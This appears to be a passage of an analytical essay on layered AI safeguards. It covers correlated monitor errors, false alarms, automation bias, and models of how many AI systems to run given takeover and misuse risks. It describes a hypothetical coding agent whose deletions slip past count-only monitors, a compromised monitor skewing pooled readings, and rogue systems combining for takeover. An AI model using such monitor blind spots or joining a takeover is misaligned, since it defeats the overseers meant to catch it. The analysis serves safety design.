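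Now suppose the checks happen only every five seconds and the original figures apply to a single monitor. Nagaraj and Lee's formulas then give an average delay of nearly three minutes. Ten independent monitors would cut it to just under 20 seconds. But if the monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average delay would stay above about 54 seconds however many monitors were added.

Some dangers can get past every monitor in place. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations, such as deletions, without recording what the agent deletes. The agent could switch from deleting scratch work to deleting the main version of a program without changing the count. Adding more monitors that only count operations wouldn't help, but adding one that records what the agent deletes would.

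Nagaraj and Lee's monitors pool their readings, so they don't quite form a best-shot structure. Pooling also lets a single compromised monitor distort the average without limit by reporting an extreme value. Using the median instead protects against this as long as fewer than half of the monitors are compromised, but it lengthens the main part of the detection delay by about 57%.

Nagaraj and Lee draw a stronger conclusion about irreversible acts, such as a payment that nobody can recall. In their model, monitoring the agent while it runs can't reduce the risk of such an act, and only removing the agent's ability to carry it out can. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the act takes no time and that monitoring doesn't affect how often agents attempt it. If a bank holds each payment until someone confirms it, monitors have time to work, but Nagaraj and Lee count that delay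 as prevention. Their result is therefore a good reason to build in such delays but gives little reason to give up on monitors. Their numbers are also illustrative, so the model doesn't show how high the floor is for any real group of monitors.

### Predicting which models fail together

A developer choosing a second monitor would want the model least likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studies rule-based and AI checks on agents' actions, cites research showing that models with more errors in common are worse at overseeing one another. Testing every pair on dangerous cases would take a lot of work, so an easier way to predict shared errors would be useful.

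In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a predictor of correlated failure in the way models write. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing both models' answers together instead of separately. Texts with similar patterns save more space. They then adjusted for the savings expected from scrambled versions of the same answers, which left differences in how the models ordered their text. The result is an indirect estimate of how differently two models produce their answers.

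Tieman and Markou compared this estimate with how much more often than expected by chance each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks. They adjusted for the models' accuracy and for how similar the models' open-ended answers were in meaning. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers (average rank correlation −0.216, 95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

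A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. But the index of excess shared errors was about twice as high in the group of pairs that wrote most alike (0.167) as in the group that wrote most differently (0.086). The index barely varied with similarity in meaning, at 0.141 in the most similar group and 0.139 in the least similar. Even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than chance would predict.

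The finding depends on the adjustment for scrambled text. Without it, pairs with a larger compression distance had slightly more shared errors, not fewer. The study also counted two wrong answers as a shared failure only if they matched, but two safeguards that miss the same attack have both failed, whatever the cause. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models by this method makes a group more reliable. The measure could help a developer decide which combinations to test first, but it is much too weak to replace the tests.

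### What an extra layer costs

An action goes ahead only if every layer approves it, so each added layer brings more false alarms. Suppose there are four independent layers, and each blocks 5% of safe actions and misses 10% of dangerous ones. Together they block 18.5% of safe actions. Among a million actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous, adding the fourth layer stops about one more dangerous action and about 43,000 more safe ones.

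That may be worth it if the one dangerous action would have caused a catastrophe. But people may turn off a safeguard that gives too many false alarms. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on Guam, killing 228 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had disabled much of a system that warned controllers when planes were too low, because it gave so many false alarms. American investigators listed this decision as a contributing cause of the crash.

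A safeguard can also cause the accident. In 1966 a nuclear reactor near Monroe, Michigan, partly melted after a metal plate its builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. An AI monitor could do similar damage if it could control other systems and was misaligned, or if an attacker took it over.

The more layers there are already, the safer a new one has to be to be worth adding. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year of a dangerous attempt, and each layer independently misses 10% of attempts. The first layer cuts the annual risk by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worth adding if its own annual chance of causing the catastrophe is below 0.9%. The fourth cuts the risk by only 0.0009 percentage points, so its own chance would have to be below about 1 in 110,000.

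People may also take less care when they know other layers exist, as the guards and wall builders in earlier sections did. Extra security can damage morale too. Regulators responded to the September 11 attacks by ordering tighter security at American nuclear plants. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found some evidence that guards at some plants felt less like valued members of a team afterward.

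The danger with AI monitors is that human reviewers will simply accept their verdicts. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes early findings that reliance on AI tools encourages "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose an AI monitor and a human reviewer would each catch 90% of dangerous actions if they worked independently, so that only 1% got past both. If the reviewer carefully checks only one in five of the actions that the monitor approves, 8.2% get past both, only slightly fewer than the 10% that would get past the monitor alone. Reviewers could avoid this by making their own decision before they see the monitor's, but they would then have to examine every action.

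## Choosing how many systems to run when the structure is uncertain

People deciding how many advanced AI systems the world should have may not know which structure a catastrophe would follow, so they can't tell whether one more system would raise or lower the risk. *The value of moral diversity*, which the research nonprofit Forethought published in April 2026, analyzes a similar choice about how many people should share power over the long-term future once AI has transformed the world.

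### Rare good actors and rare destroyers

The model has four types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly committed to the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing societies. Rivals want the same resources for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers care mainly about what happens nearby. Destroyers would ruin everything, perhaps by triggering a disaster that spreads across the universe.

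Suppose the powerholders auction off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, which leaves the distant ones to the bodhisattvas and rivals. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves a fraction

B/(R + B)

of its possible value, or nothing if there is even one destroyer.

Forethought estimates that between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 people would be bodhisattvas. Such a person needs a strong commitment to doing good (0.1% to 50% of people), a good way of reflecting on their values (10% to 50% of those) and the right moral intuitions to start from (1% to 100% of those). Rivals may be about as common as bodhisattvas. Forethought's "wild guess" for destroyers is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 people, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely.

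The table uses this range for destroyers and sets the rates of bodhisattvas and rivals at 1 in 10,000 each.

| Powerholders | Expected value if destroyers don't exist | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 1.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 8.6% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 56% | 22% |

A small group probably has no bodhisattva, so a destroyer has little to spoil and each new member is another chance of getting one. As the group grows, it becomes likely to have a bodhisattva already, and a new member then mostly adds the risk of a destroyer. Forethought puts the turning point at about 10,000 people.

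The best number of systems to run depends more on how common good actors are than on how common destroyers are. With destroyers at 1 in a million and the other rates as in the table, it is about 27,000. Making destroyers a hundred times as common lowers it to about 5,500, while making bodhisattvas and rivals a hundred times as common lowers it to about 500.

Forethought doubts that one person could destroy so much, because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. Without such destroyers, adding powerholders helps until there are about a million. A large group could also agree to pay for things that everyone values a little. If each person values such a good at a fraction m of their favourite use of the money, the deal benefits them only when at least 1/m people join.

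In Forethought's models, the optimal number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, and Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is higher. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. They also assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. Members of a clique from one AI company would be much more alike, so there would be fewer separate chances that one of them is a bodhisattva.

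### The same trade-off for AI systems

For AI systems, let a failure mean that a system turns against people. Suppose there is a probability w that one failure is enough for catastrophe, because nothing can stop a rogue system in time. With probability 1 − w every system must fail, because any loyal system could stop the rest. If each of n systems fails independently with probability p, the risk is

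w × (1 − (1 − p)^n) + (1 − w) × p^n.

An added system raises the first part by w × p(1 − p)^n, since it does harm there only if it fails and all the others hold up. It lowers the second part by (1 − w) × p^n(1 − p), since it helps there only if it holds up and all the others fail. Adding it therefore lowers the risk only if

w/(1 − w) < (p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

When only one system is running, the right-hand side is 1, so adding a second helps exactly when w is below one half, whatever p is. If the two systems are equally likely to fail, the second is as likely to be rogue while the first is loyal as the reverse, even if their failures are correlated. The condition is stricter when the second system is less safe than the first. For example, if the first fails 1% of the time and the second would fail 5% of the time, independently, adding the second helps only if w is below 16%.

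When the systems are equally safe, the condition for adding another gets stricter each time. A third system helps only if w is below p. If p is 5%, a fourth helps only if w is below about 0.28%. The table shows the overall risk when p is 5%.

| Number of systems | w = 0.1% | w = 1% | w = 10% | w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
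| 4 | 0.02% | 0.19% | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.40% | 4.0% | 20% |

The best number of systems is four when w is 0.1%, three when it is 1% and two when it is 10%. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because nobody has measured w for any real catastrophe.

If w is low, running too many systems is a smaller mistake than running only one. As n grows, the risk approaches w, because almost certainly some systems will fail and others won't. At p = 5% and w = 1%, even a thousand systems are safer than one. Making each system safer reduces the best number to run. If p were 0.5% instead, two systems would be better than three.

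The number of systems is also politically disputed. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and spreading AI widely reduces it. He says many AI safety thinkers would prefer fewer models under tight control. The two sides may partly disagree about w. Someone who fears one company dominating the world wants other systems able to resist it, while someone who fears engineered pandemics sees each new system as another possible source. With p at 5%, the rule favours a single system only if w is at least one half, and more than four only if w is below about 0.015%.

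However, the rule covers only the two extreme structures. If a catastrophe requires a fixed share of the systems to fail, running more systems can make it much less likely.

### When failures have a common cause

In the mixture from earlier sections, where g is the chance of a shared draw, the shared part of the risk is g × p for any number of systems. The best number of systems therefore stays the same, but the choice matters less. With w at 1% and g at 0.5, the risk is 5% with one system, 2.67% with two and 2.58% with three.

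The best number of systems can change if failures are correlated under one structure but not the other. Suppose that when one failure is enough for catastrophe, the danger comes from different malicious users acting independently, and that when every system must fail, it comes from a flaw that similar training gives them all. The right-hand side of the rule is then multiplied by 1 − g. If g is 0.9, a second system helps only if w is below about 9%, so a single system is best at w = 10%.

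Dung and Mai conclude that developers should proceed more cautiously if the failures of all their safety techniques are highly correlated. The same advice applies to choosing how many systems to run. When correlation removes most of the benefit of extra systems, making each one safer matters more than getting the number right.

### Several hazards at once

Knowing the structure of every hazard would not remove this trade-off, because the same systems can pose several hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that different routes to catastrophe need not all follow the same formula. The routes also affect one another, since competition can weaken safeguards, and failures inside an organisation can give more people access to a dangerous system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes harms that come from a single AI from those that arise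 between several AIs, and lists different measures for each.

Electrical engineers have a simple version of this problem. A relay contact can fail open, so that no current flows, or stick shut, so that the current never stops. If n contacts run in parallel, the circuit can't close only if all of them fail open, but it can't open if even one sticks. With q_o and q_s as the probabilities of the two faults, the circuit works with probability

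(1 − q_s)^n − q_o^n.

Wu, Yao and Wang applied this to a type of circuit breaker with three contacts in *Optimization design on reliability of three-state electrical redundant system*. Over a year, three contacts work with probability 98.86%, while two would work with probability 99.24%. A calculation that ignored sticking would give 99.999% for three. Forethought's model has the same form, with destroyers corresponding to stuck contacts and easygoers to open ones.

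Suppose each AI system has a 0.1% chance of helping someone release a pathogen, where one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 5% chance of joining a takeover that any loyal system could stop. Adding the two risks gives 5.1% for one system, 0.45% for two, 0.31% for three and 0.40% for four, so three is best.

Progress on one hazard can change the best number of systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that solving alignment would remove the risk of takeover by misaligned AI but leave others, including misuse of aligned AI and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Evidence that a misaligned takeover is unrealistic might make misuse more likely, perhaps because an obedient system is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. In the example, cutting the 5% to 0.5% lowers the best number from three to two. Below 0.1%, the best number is one.

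### Choosing the threshold as well as the number

Designers can sometimes reduce both kinds of failure by changing k. If a circuit closes only when two of three relays close, it takes two faults to stop it from either closing or opening. If faults are independent and occur at Wu and colleagues' rates, this circuit would fail about 0.01% of the time, compared with nearly 0.8% for two contacts in parallel. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule like this is the best design for relay circuits or juries.

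Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, worked out the best k for n independent parts. For a panel that reviews an AI agent's actions, it is the following number, rounded up:

(ln κ − n × ln r) / ln(t/r).

Here κ is the relative cost of approving unsafe actions, weighted by how often they come up. Compared with an unsafe action, a reviewer is t times as likely to approve a safe one and r times as likely to reject it. For the five reviewers in the earlier example, who approve 20% of unsafe actions and reject 10% of safe ones, t is 4.5 and r is 0.125. With κ at 0.1, the formula gives 2.26, which rounds up to the same three approvals as before. A panel of ten such reviewers should require six approvals.

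This works only for actions that need the panel's approval. If a system can cause a catastrophe without that approval, k is still one for that hazard.

### How the structure could change

Greater capability can lower the number of systems a takeover requires, and better defences can raise it. Suppose there are five equally capable systems, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, and a takeover requires 4.5 times the present capability of one system. The next table assumes that rogue systems can combine their capabilities perfectly.

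| Capability relative to defences | Systems needed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 22.6% |

The systems in the last row are no more likely to turn against people than those in the first. Doubling the strength of the defences would move the world back up one row.

Defences have sometimes improved only after an attack. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls that in 1988 one student's self-copying program infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. People responded by creating a dedicated emergency team. A society can learn this way only from an attack it survives.

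The number needed could also fall without anyone training a new model. James Tillman explains in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter that some models keep improving when given much more computing power per task than they used in training. He thinks AI companies have begun to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some areas. He also thinks it makes dangerous abilities much harder to rule out. A test might correctly find that an attack takes three systems with a given amount of computing power, even though a single system could carry it out with a hundred times as much.

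These changes matter most when nobody can withdraw a system, as with a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Suppose w is 1% this decade and 60% in the next, with p at 5% in both. If developers can add and remove systems freely, they should run three this decade and one in the next. If they have to keep the same number throughout, they should choose it using the average w, 30.5%, which makes two the best number.

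### Observations that would identify the structure

Past incidents can put limits on k. If harm followed when only two systems had failed, k was at most two under those conditions. If two failed and no harm followed, k may have been higher, or people may have been lucky.

Suppose w starts at 10% and that, even where one failure is enough, a failure leads to catastrophe only half the time. Each harmless failure then halves the odds that one is enough. Two would lower w to 2.7%, which is low enough to make a third system worthwhile if p is 5%. But this update requires failures of the dangerous kind. An agent that cheats on a test and does no further harm is little evidence about one that is trying to seize power.

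Controlled tests would be more informative. Researchers could give one agent a harmful task in a closed network, then repeat the test with one, two and four other agents trying to stop it. If the attacker succeeds just as often against four defenders as against none, extra systems offer little protection against that attack. Giving the attacker helpers instead would show how many it needs to succeed. Repeating the tests with ten times as many agents on both sides would help show whether success takes a fixed number of attackers or a fixed share. Repeating them with larger computing budgets would show how quickly the answer might change.

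Researchers would also need to check whether a new system has the access and permission to stop the others, because a loyal system that can't intervene doesn't raise k. For extinction, the historical record is also biased because survivors can observe only failures that didn't kill everyone, so a long run of harmless failures is weaker evidence than it seems.
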